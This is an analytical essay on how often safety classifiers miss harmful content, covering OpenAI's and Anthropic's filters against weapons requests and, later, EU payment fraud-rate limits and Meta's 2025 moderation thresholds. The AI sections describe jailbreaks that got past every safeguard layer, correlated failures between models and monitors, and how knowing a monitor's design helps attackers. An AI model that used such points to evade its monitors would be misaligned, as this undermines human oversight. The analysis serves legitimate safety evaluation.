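The 96.0% is the share of all biology-related content that the topical classifier recognises, and most of that content is harmless. The miss rate for dangerous requests may therefore differ from 4%. It will be higher if those requests look less like ordinary biology than a student's homework does, and may be close to zero if they are full of technical terms. The test's labels were also synthetic, which usually means that another model assigned them, so the 96.0% partly measures agreement with that model.

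The reasoning monitor's 83.8% is the share of dangerous examples it caught in a test set that biology experts labelled by hand. OpenAI built this set from borderline cases and from successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor therefore probably misses less than 16% of ordinary dangerous requests. It may miss more than 16% of new kinds of attack, since the test set could include only known ones.

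When the topical classifier wrongly flags a conversation, the reasoning monitor reads it and the user may notice nothing, but a wrong flag from the reasoning monitor denies the user a legitimate answer. OpenAI accepted more of these wrong flags to catch more dangerous content. The 64.7% precision figure does not measure how often they occur in practice, because dangerous content is presumably far more common in the test set than in live traffic.

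The same table lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both filters, a term OpenAI doesn't define there. The recall figures beside it, which give the share of dangerous content caught, are lower, so "system reliability" must measure something else, though a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated all of these figures. GPT-5's filters used the same models, so the company did not test them again. But recall depends on the content as well as the filter. GPT-5 writes different answers from ChatGPT agent, and it was the first model in this risk category that OpenAI offered to outside developers for use in their own products. OpenAI was therefore applying an older measurement, the 83.8%, to new traffic.

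### How a recall floor becomes a threshold

OpenAI chose the topical classifier's threshold by setting a recall floor, which required the classifier to catch at least 95% of relevant content. To turn a recall floor into a threshold, an operator runs the classifier on labelled examples and picks the highest threshold at which it still catches the required share of relevant examples.

That maximum depends on what the operator wants to guarantee. Suppose the operator has 200 harmful examples and wants to miss no more than 5% of harmful items. Allowing 10 misses, which is 5% of 200, guarantees only that the classifier met the target on those 200 examples.

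Conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing thresholds, allows 9. Its reasoning starts with one new harmful item, drawn in the same way as the 200. Among the 201 items together, the new one is equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest, and so on. If the operator sets the threshold so that k of the original n examples fall below it, and just under the score of the next one, the classifier misses the new item when it ranks among the lowest k + 1. The chance of a miss is therefore

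(k + 1) / (n + 1).

With 9 allowed misses, this is 10/201, or 4.98%. With 10, it is 11/201, or 5.47%, which is over the target.

The conformal guarantee means that if many operators each drew their own 200 examples and followed the rule, their classifiers would miss, on average, at most 5% of new harmful items. Some classifiers would miss more than 5%, and no operator would know whether its own was one of them. An operator that wants to be 95% confident that its own threshold meets the 5% limit has to use a confidence bound, which allows only 4 misses among the 200 examples.

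| Rule | Misses allowed in 200 | Average miss rate on new items | Chance that this operator's miss rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| 95% confidence bound | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Conformal risk control suits an operator that runs many filters and cares about their combined performance. For a single filter against weapons requests, a 45% chance of exceeding the target is hard to call a guarantee. However, the stricter rule wrongly flags more requests, because the operator must lower the threshold far enough to catch five more of its hardest examples.

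All three rules, like any ceiling, fail once people adapt their requests to the filter, whether the number chosen is 10, 9 or 4.

OpenAI did not publish the number of examples or say which rule it followed, so readers cannot tell how reliable its 95% floor is. If the measured 96.0% came from 200 examples, the classifier missed 8, and there is about a one in three chance that its true miss rate is above 5%. If it came from 2,000 examples, with 80 misses, that chance falls to about 2%.

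### Multiplying the layers

A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and both filters let it through. The published figures make it tempting to multiply these chances. On the hardest set of prompts, which experienced testers with doctorates in relevant fields had written, ChatGPT agent gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time and an unsafe one 12.1% of the time. The two filters together catch 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%, and miss 19.6%. The product is

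0.121 × 0.196 = 0.024,

or about 2.4%. OpenAI did not publish this number, and it would be wrong to treat it as the share of dangerous requests that succeed.

One problem is that the three factors come from different test sets. The model's figure comes from testers' prompts, the topical classifier's from ordinary traffic, and the reasoning monitor's from earlier misses and borderline cases. OpenAI also tested the model on a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling live traffic, where 3.1% of its answers were unsafe. Using that figure instead lowers the product to 0.6% without any change to the filters.

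Multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the requests that fool the model also tend to fool the filters, more will get through than the product implies. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this by putting several versions of 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and recording which ones it answered. Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, with each threshold set to flag 1% of a collection of harmless prompts. Four were guards that read the text of the request, and three read the model's internal activity.

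On the version that the model answered most often, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3 had the highest ratio, catching 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Its overall recall therefore came mostly from requests that would have done no harm without it, because the model refused them.

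Karne's data also show how inaccurate it can be to multiply the failure rates of the model and the guard. In another version of the requests, the model answered 11.0%. The table compares the share of requests that would get past both if they failed independently with the share that actually did.

| Guard | Expected if failures were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.5% | 7.1% |
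| Qwen3Guard | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The actual share is two to three times the product for every guard. Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the monitors relying on the same features of a request to recognise harm.

Adding more monitors did not solve the problem. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that the model refused in one version and answered in another. In 15 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent failures would predict, though by at most about 13%. The 1% limit on wrong flags was a larger difficulty. A pair in which either monitor can raise a flag produces more wrong flags than one monitor, so both need stricter thresholds to stay within the limit. Under that limit, no such pair did better than the best single monitor, which let through 153 of the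 344 requests. All seven together let through 184.

These results may not carry over fully to OpenAI. Karne tested openly available guards and his own probes, and the guards read only the request. OpenAI's reasoning monitor also reads the model's answer, where dangerous content may be easier to recognise however the user asked for it. If the monitor's failures overlapped with the model's as much as the failures of Karne's guards overlapped with Gemma's, the 2.4% would rise to roughly 5% to 7%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether they overlap that much.

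Testing the layers together avoids these assumptions. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get weapons-related answers from GPT-5 and submitted 277 promising results. OpenAI sorted these into six kinds and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged that the other two were not harmful.

A monitor with a recall of 83.8% would block all 58 attacks only about once in 28,000 tries, so these attacks must have been easier to detect than the hard cases in the monitor's test set. With no misses in 58 attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. But if attacks of the same kind always succeeded or failed together, the competition's 58 attacks would count as only six trials, and the upper bound would be 39%.

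The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got one of its attacks on GPT-5 past every layer, which showed that the true figure was not zero.

### Anthropic's two measures

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. The rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a new generation of the system and reports two main measures of its errors.

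The refusal rate is the share of live traffic that the filter blocks. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported 0.38% for the first version and considered that rate a barrier to wider use. The new system's rate was 0.05% of queries. Anthropic measured it in a shadow deployment on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. In such a deployment, a system usually scores traffic without acting on it.

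A refusal rate counts both correct and incorrect refusals, so at most 0.05% of that traffic would have been blocked by mistake. That limit is useful to a company worried about annoying its customers. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the filter missed, because a filter that Anthropic had switched off would miss all of them and have a refusal rate of zero.

For the other measure, Anthropic divides the number of high-risk vulnerabilities testers find by the number of queries they send. Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could find one strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about weapons. They call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it produces answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an answer from a model with no safeguards. The 95% intervals in the table treat each vulnerability found as an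 independent event.

| System | Findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
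| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last row as the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated. The point estimates fall from row to row, but all the intervals overlap one another. Overlapping intervals can conceal a real difference, so a direct comparison is useful. If the final system were as easy to defeat as the two classifiers in sequence, testers who sent it 198,000 of the combined 767,000 queries would find at most one of the six vulnerabilities in it about 51% of the time. If it were as easy to defeat as the previous generation, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

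The true uncertainty is probably larger. Testers refine their attempts over many hours, so the 198,000 queries are not independent trials. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. The results depend on the testers' skill too. For the version with two classifiers in sequence, no participant in the reward programme found a strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

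The improvement in refusals also looks smaller in the table than in the headline comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the previous generation, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% did not come from the new design. The clearest gain was in computing power, since the final system needs only 3.5% of the extra computation that the previous generation needed.

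Neither measure is a miss rate. The number of findings per thousand queries includes failed attempts in its denominator, along with any that the model would have refused without a filter, so it would fall if testers sent more queries that had no chance of succeeding. Comparing it with OpenAI's 83.8% therefore cannot show which company has the better filter.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring a miss rate in a test on about 7,000 recorded attempts by testers whose work had not gone into training the classifiers. With a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. They caution that their method may understate the success rate. The attacks were also designed against other filters, so the test does not show how well attacks designed against the probe itself would work.

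### When a threshold meets different traffic

OpenAI's recall floor limits misses but not wrong flags. Anthropic mostly did the reverse. For several of its classifiers, it set the threshold so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then tested how well they resisted attack.

A false positive rate set on one collection of traffic may not hold on another. Karne set his monitors' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, then applied the same thresholds to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar public collection, where they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts. At those rates, a service that expected 10,000 wrong flags per million harmless messages would get 20,000 to 36,000.

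Correcting the threshold reduces wrong flags but makes the monitors miss more requests. To bring wrong flags on LMSYS-Chat-1M back down to 1%, Karne had to use thresholds that flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. At those thresholds, WildGuard let through 258 of the 344 requests, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard let through 330, up from 245.

Anthropic's figures moved in the opposite direction. At thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, the previous generation refused 0.073% of live traffic and the single classifier 0.038%. Cunningham and colleagues had therefore set both classifiers more cautiously than a 0.1% limit on live traffic would have required. Because one classifier refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the other despite the same limit on WildChat, an operator cannot apply a single correction factor to every filter and has to measure the rate again on its own traffic.

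### Tests without the filters

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI turned off its production classifiers for these tests, so the results measure the model alone and do not update the 2025 recall figures. The company also warns that the error rates in its tests of challenging prompts do not represent average traffic, because it built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

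OpenAI reports the results of these tests more fully than it reported the monitor's recall in 2025. It gives 95% confidence intervals for its results on known jailbreaks, and half of the prompts come from an attacking model whose output it did not use in training. In another test, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI plots the pass rate as n increases.

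An average success rate can make a model sound safer against repeated attacks than it is. Astra resisted prompt injection 99.79% of the time on average, up from 96.23% for the model before it. If attempts were independent, someone with 100 tries would have about a 19% chance of defeating Astra at least once, a large improvement on about 98% for the earlier model but still a substantial risk.

### "Users cannot cause severe harm"

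OpenAI also makes a much stronger claim in the documents that contain the recall figures. It wrote that with ChatGPT agent's safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", and it repeated the sentence for GPT-5. Read alone, the sentence is a guarantee that users will cause no severe harm through those pathways.

Both documents also acknowledge a risk that, after release, someone will discover a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most questions in a field. The UK AI Security Institute had already found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI was still working on a fix for the institute's attack on GPT-5, which got past every layer, when it published the claim that users cannot cause severe harm.

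The claim and the admission are compatible only if a missed request does not necessarily lead to severe harm, and OpenAI argues that it does not. According to its threat model, developed with outside biosecurity experts, someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months. If that person needed 20 dangerous answers and one attempt in 50 got through, they would have to make 1,000 attempts on average, and the safeguards would stop 980 of them. Each blocked attempt would give OpenAI a chance to notice the person and close the account. By this argument, a filter with 83.8% recall can contribute to a much stronger overall guarantee.

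A universal jailbreak removes most of that protection, because a person who has a working strategy may need few failed attempts to get the remaining answers. The argument then depends on OpenAI detecting the search for the strategy or the conversations that follow it. OpenAI believes it would have detected the institute's attack on GPT-5, because developing it would have set off numerous flags and led to a ban. It also ran two days of testers' ChatGPT agent traffic through its enforcement process, which picked out every active tester for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is encouraging, but professional testers send many suspicious requests in a short time, and a patient person who spread them over several accounts would be harder to find. OpenAI says it has measures against this but published no test of them.

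OpenAI has also said how it will find and fix misses. A dedicated team looks for new jailbreaks on social media, in live traffic and through a programme that pays researchers who report them. The team checks that the attack works and that the filters missed it, then patches the filters. If necessary, it updates the policy and the tests or asks for the model to be retrained. The procedure covers every universal jailbreak the company discovers, so one confirmed miss is enough to start it.

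OpenAI treats each universal jailbreak as a defect to repair, regardless of the 83.8% figure. This is a lower threshold for action than the reference-point reading would suggest, since an operator that expected to miss 16% of dangerous content might ignore one more case. The procedure's weakness is that it starts only after someone has found the jailbreak, and OpenAI did not publish a deadline for the repair.

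Cunningham and colleagues make a weaker claim than OpenAI, writing that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually adapt. Their paper covers filter design rather than incident handling, but it describes one response to known misses. Anthropic's researchers studied the weaknesses that testers had found in the previous generation and changed what the classifier reads to address them.

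### What the companies withhold

The safeguards section of each 2025 card is a public summary of an internal report. An internal advisory group used the full report to decide that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI left out details that it considered unsuitable for publication, including information that could help attackers.

Some evidence suggests that information about how a monitor works helps attackers get past it. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute the monitor's design, content policy and written reasoning, and said that this made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. The institute then found a way past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the model through OpenAI's developer service and found only a possible route past the monitoring, and that route badly degraded the answers. The two teams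 may also have differed in skill and time, so this is not a controlled comparison.

A breakdown of errors by type of request could be just as useful to an attacker, as Hu conceded about the Safety-Flag benchmark. Because such misuse is so serious, operators have good reason to keep both the breakdown and the monitor's design private.

The argument is much weaker for the size of a test set. Learning that a monitor caught 83.8% of 500 examples, rather than of 50, doesn't help anyone get past it, but it does show other readers how precise the figure is. With 500 examples, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 80% to 87%, and with 50 it would run from about 71% to 93%. The argument is also much weaker for the rule behind the 95% floor, and for whether the monitor tends to fail on the answers that the model gets wrong. OpenAI could publish each of these as a single number.

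Secrecy also means the public has to rely on the company's own account. The institute saw more than outsiders can, but readers of the GPT-5 card get OpenAI's summary of the institute's findings.

Other researchers have published part of what they know. Karne released his requests with the monitors' scores but withheld the model's harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues described the weaknesses of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers in the paper that introduced its successor, and gave the number of findings and queries for every system they tested. Readers can therefore work out that the difference between 1 finding in 198,000 queries and 5 in 569,000 could easily be chance. They cannot do the same calculation with OpenAI's recall figures.

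## The fraud-rate limits in European payment law

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how many misses by their safety classifiers are too many, and neither has published a number. European Union law sets a fraud limit for banks and other payment providers. A provider whose fraud stays above a fixed share of its online payments for two quarters in a row loses the right to let some customers pay without an extra security check.

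That check is strong customer authentication. Customers must prove who they are with at least two kinds of evidence from among something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) has governed these checks since September 2019. It also lists exemptions, because checking every small purchase would be inconvenient. The exemption in Article 18, called transaction risk analysis, relies on a classifier.

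### When a provider may skip the check

The provider must combine several risk factors, including the customer's past spending and location, into a risk score for each payment. It may skip authentication if the score is low enough and its real-time analysis has found no warning sign, such as malware or an abnormal spending pattern. The provider's recent fraud rate must also be at or below a "reference fraud rate", which is lower for larger payments.

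| Payments up to | Limit for remote card payments | Fraud allowed in €2 billion of card payments | Limit for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €2.6 million | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | €1.2 million | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | €200,000 | 0.005% |

A flag from this classifier sends the customer to authentication rather than blocking the payment, so a wrong flag delays a genuine customer by a few seconds and may lose the shop a sale. A miss is a fraudulent payment that goes through without authentication.

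The reference fraud rate is a ceiling, despite its name. If a provider's limit is 0.06% and its fraud rate for a quarter is 0.07%, Article 20 requires it to tell its national authority immediately and describe how it will get back below the limit. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments of that size. It may start again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has given the authority evidence of the improvement.

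### What the rate counts

Article 19 defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90-day period. This is a residual rate, like Meta's published prevalence figures for harmful posts, so it does not show what share of attempted fraud the provider caught.

Two providers can therefore have the same fraud rate but very different detectors. Suppose each handles €2 billion of card payments in a quarter and lets through €1 million of fraud, a rate of 0.05%. The first faced €4 million of attempted fraud and missed 25% of it, while the second faced €20 million and missed 5%. The law treats them alike, although the second provider's miss rate is one-fifth of the first's. If criminals made 40% more attempts against either provider, its fraud rate would rise to 0.07% with no change in its detector.

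The calculation includes payments of every size, whether the provider authenticated or exempted them. One fraudulent payment of €5,000 counts as much as fifty of €100, even though it is too large to be exempted. A provider can therefore lose the exemption because of fraud on payments it authenticated.

In other respects the figure is more reliable than the error rates in the previous sections. It covers all the provider's live traffic, so it doesn't depend on how closely a test set resembles real use. Victims of payment fraud have a reason to report it, so misses are much easier to count than for a content filter. The figure includes fraud even if the provider later recovers the money. Auditors must also examine the method, the model and the reported rates every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every third year after that.

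### From the limit to the score threshold

The provider with €1 million of fraud in €2 billion of payments is below the 0.06% limit, so it may exempt payments up to €250. If fraud rises to €1.4 million, or 0.07%, and stays there for a second quarter, the provider may exempt only payments up to €100. To keep the €250 band, it has to cut fraud by at least €200,000 in one of those two quarters.

The obvious step is for the provider to lower the score threshold above which it asks for authentication. Suppose it exempts €500 million of payments, which contain €600,000 of the fraud, and authentication would stop three quarters of the fraud in any payments it is applied to. The results then depend on how well the score separates fraud from ordinary payments. In the table, the riskiest 5% of exempted payments by value contain 35% of the exempted fraud, the riskiest 10% contain 50%, and the riskiest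 20% contain 65%. These shares are invented for illustration.

| Exempted payments newly sent to authentication | Value | Fraud prevented | New fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €0 | 0.070% |
| Riskiest 5% | €25 million | €157,500 | 0.062% |
| Riskiest 10% | €50 million | €225,000 | 0.059% |
| Riskiest 20% | €100 million | €292,500 | 0.055% |
| Half, chosen at random | €250 million | €225,000 | 0.059% |

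A provider can keep its band by authenticating the riskiest tenth of its exempted payments by value. A provider with no usable risk score could get the same result by authenticating half of them at random, but it would inconvenience customers on five times the value of payments. The limit therefore gives providers a reason to use a good detector, even though it sets no requirement for the detector's miss rate.

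In the table, moving from the riskiest 10% to the riskiest 20% would prevent another €67,500 of fraud, but it would not qualify the provider for another exemption band, because its fraud rate would still be above the next limit of 0.01%. A provider that cared only about the exemption would set its threshold just strictly enough to keep its fraud rate below 0.06%.

The provider could also refuse suspicious payments outright, or stop exempting payments from the shops where most of the fraud occurs. Another option is to take on more safe business. If its payments rose from €2 billion to €2.4 billion, €1.4 million of fraud would be only 0.058% of the total, and the provider could keep exempting payments in that band even though customers and banks had lost just as much money.

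### Two quarters above the limit

Waiting for a second quarter protects small providers from chance rises in fraud. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. A provider with €2 million of payments a quarter and a long-run fraud rate of 0.05% would expect about 13 frauds of that size. Sixteen would put it over the 0.06% limit, and chance alone would produce 16 or more in about 25% of quarters. Two such quarters in a row would occur about 6% of the time. At a provider with €2 billion of payments a quarter, random variation in the rate is so small that a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% almost certainly has a cause other than chance.

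The delay also weakens the limit. A provider at 0.07% can keep using the exemption for about six months, during which the provider in the example would let through €400,000 more fraud than the limit allows. A provider whose rate alternated each quarter between 0.10% and 0.06% would average 0.08% but never lose the €250 band, because it would not exceed the limit for two quarters in a row. But it would have to report each excess and explain how it was responding, and an authority would presumably notice the pattern.

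A provider that loses the exemption may regain it too easily. While it is barred from exempting payments between €100 and €250, it has to authenticate them unless another exemption applies, so its fraud rate should fall. It can resume after one quarter at or below 0.06%. But the extra checks were in place during that quarter, so the rate gives little evidence about what will happen once the provider removes them, unless it has also improved its detector.

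### Fraud on exempted payments

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The rate for card payments was 0.033%. Remote card payments, which include online purchases, had a rate of 0.091%, thirteen times that of in-person ones.

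The average fraud rate of 0.091% includes payments that fall outside the authentication rules, such as some payments to shops outside the area, and these have much higher fraud rates. It also combines providers with very different records. The average therefore doesn't establish that the typical provider should be restricted to the €100 band.

Providers use transaction risk analysis more than any other exemption for remote card payments. In 2024, it accounted for about 29%, by number, of the remote card payments that went through without authentication. The table gives the fraud rates, by value, for the main groups of these payments.

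| Reason for no authentication | First half of 2022 | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Payment started by the merchant under an earlier agreement | 0.12% | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Reported as outside the rules for other reasons | 0.14% | 0.18% | 0.16% |

The 0.08% fraud rate on payments exempted through risk analysis is above the 0.06% limit, but this does not mean that providers broke the law. The limit applies to each provider's payments as a whole, and some of these payments were presumably in the €100 band, where the limit is 0.13%.

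Within the area, card payments without authentication had about twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones. Part of that gap may come from differences between the payments themselves. Among credit transfers, such differences were strong enough that authenticated transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempted ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to providers authenticating the riskier transfers, and to exemptions for types of transfer that criminals rarely target, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

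Newer figures cover only the euro area. Fraud there rose 8% from a year earlier to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). Credit-transfer fraud grew about 15%, while card fraud fell slightly.

### How providers could use the room below the limit

A fixed limit with a fixed consequence removes much of the discretion that Anthropic and OpenAI kept. A provider knows in advance what will happen if it exceeds the limit, so its fraud team can argue for a stricter threshold before the provider loses the exemption for that band of payments.

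A provider can work out with the same certainty how much fraud it can allow before it loses an exemption. One with a rate of 0.03% could loosen its threshold until fraud doubled and still keep the €250 band. The main reason not to is that providers that skip authentication have to pay for unauthorised payments. That incentive may be weaker in practice, since customers still bore 38% of the reported losses from card fraud in 2024, though this figure covers all card payments and not only the exempted ones.

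Credit transfers offer some evidence that providers do not always use an exemption that their fraud rates allow. Remote transfers had a fraud rate of about 0.001% in 2024, a fifth of the strictest limit. Slovenia had the highest national rate for credit transfers, 0.006%, which was still below the limits for the €100 and €250 bands. Yet providers rarely used the transaction risk analysis exemption for transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest that providers may be putting security ahead of convenience. Providers also need this exemption less, because three others cover about 70% of the remote transfers that go through without authentication.

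The share of unauthenticated remote card payments exempted through risk analysis grew from about 26% in early 2022 to 31% in late 2024, while the fraud rate on those payments fell. If providers had been loosening their thresholds to use up the allowance, that rate would more likely have risen. But these are totals for the whole area, so a few careless providers could go unnoticed among many careful ones.

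Because the fraud rate is averaged over all payments, a provider can take more risk on some payments than on others and still comply. Suppose it authenticates €1.8 billion of payments with a fraud rate of 0.03% and exempts €200 million with a rate of 0.33%. Its overall rate is exactly 0.06%, so it complies, even though fraud is eleven times as common among the exempted payments. Article 21 requires providers to record fraud separately for each exemption, so a supervisor could see the difference by asking for those records, but not from the overall rate.

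Selection can also happen between companies. A card payment involves at least two providers, the customer's bank and the shop's payment processor, and either may apply the exemption. The EBA has confirmed that only the provider applying it needs a fraud rate below the limit. A shop with a fraud problem could therefore look for a processor with a low overall rate, whose other customers' safe payments would dilute the shop's fraud.

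### Fraud that arrives late or falls outside the count

Many customers find a fraudulent payment only when they read a statement, so some will report it after the quarter has ended. If a provider with €1.4 million of fraud knew of only four fifths of it when it calculated its rate, the result would be 0.056% instead of 0.07%, and the provider would appear to be within the limit. Article 19 does not specify how long a provider should wait before finalising its rate. The annual audit has to ensure that the figures are complete, but it may come months after the provider should have lost the exemption. The EBA and ECB describe a similar problem with losses, which providers may record in a later period than the fraud that caused them.

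A provider's fraud rate also depends on how it classifies its payments. The rate covers payments that the provider authenticated or exempted, so on the wording of Article 19 a payment outside the authentication rules counts toward neither the fraud nor the total. Suppose the provider at 0.07% reported €200 million of its payments as outside the rules, and these had a fraud rate of 0.17%. Its official rate would fall to 0.059%, although the provider had not prevented any fraud.

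Providers reported 26% of their unauthenticated remote card payments in 2024 as outside the rules for reasons other than the merchant having started them. The EBA and ECB consider this share high, given the EBA's earlier guidance, and want further investigation into whether providers applied the rules correctly. Their report does not accuse any provider of reclassifying payments to stay below a fraud-rate limit, and misunderstanding could explain the figure equally well. The official rates may therefore leave out payments they should cover.

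Criminals can also shift to other types of fraud. In 2024 card fraud rose by 4% and credit-transfer fraud by 24%. Scams that trick customers into making the payment themselves accounted for 74% of the value of credit-transfer fraud, up from 65% a year earlier. The ECB (2025) concluded that authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that new types are increasing. A bank could therefore stay well below its card limit while its customers lost more money through transfers. The increase would also be unlikely to breach the limits for transfers, since the average fraud rate would have to grow fivefold to reach even the strictest one.

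The published totals do not show how many providers exceeded a limit, how many lost a band, or whether any changed their score thresholds near the end of a quarter. Supervisors could find out, because providers must give their fraud rates to national authorities and the EBA on request. If providers tune their thresholds to the limits, many of those rates should lie just below 0.06% and 0.13%, with few just above. The regulation does not require providers to publish their rates, so the public knows the limits but not how close any particular bank is to them. Anthropic, by contrast, published its classifier's miss rate but set no limit on it.

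### The new Payment Services Regulation

The regulation required the EBA to review the limits by March 2021, but the consolidated text of September 2023 still contains the original limits. The EU is now replacing the directive they are based on. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reported that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, and that the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation's rules would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably from late 2028 or early 2029.

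The main change is that a bank will have to refund the full amount if a criminal impersonates it and persuades a customer to send money, provided that the customer promptly tells the bank and the police. Legal 500 notes that customers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence will not be entitled to a refund, but the bank will have to prove either. Investment and romance scams remain excluded.

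Refunds give banks a reason to reduce fraud at any level, whereas the present limits do so only when a bank's fraud rate is near a threshold. Under the new right, a bank will save money on each covered scam it prevents, whether its fraud rate is 0.001% or 0.01%. Neither Legal 500's summary nor The Paypers' mentions the reference fraud rates, so they don't show whether the limits will change.

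## Meta's higher bar for removing posts in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its systems were removing too many harmless posts. It said it would raise the level of confidence required before they removed a post, and accepted that more harmful posts would stay up as a result.

### One or two mistakes in every ten removals

Shortly before the change, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that "our error rates are too high", The National News Desk reported. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and in January it estimated that one to two of every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. It repeated the estimate, which excluded actions against large spam attacks, in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

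Meta's estimate of one to two mistakes in every ten removals implies a precision of 80% to 90%. The false-positive rate, which is the share of acceptable posts that Meta removed, could be far lower than 10%. If Meta took down 1% of all posts, it would have wrongly removed only 0.1% to 0.2% of all posts.

When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the change in a video, he said that accidentally censoring "just 1% of posts" would affect millions of people (Zuckerberg, 2025, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*). The 1% was hypothetical, but a listener could easily take it for a measurement. At a precision of 80% to 90%, Meta would have to remove between 5% and 10% of everything people post to wrongly remove 1% of posts. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported removing less than 1% in total.

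### What Meta changed

Meta's filters had scanned for every kind of violation. Zuckerberg said they would now focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would wait for a user report before acting on anything else. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" from the filters before removing content. He called this a tradeoff and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Meta said that by the end of March it had raised the thresholds of its automated systems and paused some that made too many mistakes so it could work on them. It also required several layers of review before some removals. For teenagers, however, it continued to hide less severe material, such as bullying, without waiting for a report.

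These steps cause Meta to miss violating posts in different ways. When Meta waits for reports, a post stays up until somebody objects, and nobody may object in a group whose members all agree with it. When removal requires two reviews, either reviewer can keep a post up. If each reviewer would independently remove 90% of violating posts and 10% of harmless ones, together they would remove 81% of the violating posts and 1% of the harmless ones.

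The effect of a higher threshold depends on the posts that score between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose 150 of 1,000 removals are mistakes, and the new threshold would leave up the 200 posts the system was least sure about. If half of those 200 are harmless, Meta avoids 100 mistakes and leaves up 100 posts that break its rules. If only a quarter are harmless, it avoids 50 mistakes and leaves up 150 violating posts. Precision was 85% before the change in both cases, so Meta's estimate of one to two mistakes in ten removals is not enough to calculate how many violating posts stay up for each mistake avoided. That calculation requires the precision of the removals Meta gave up, which it has not published.

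Treating severe violations differently is easier to defend. Hu's cost formula gives a missed case of child exploitation much more weight than a missed insult, so the two should have different thresholds.

### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

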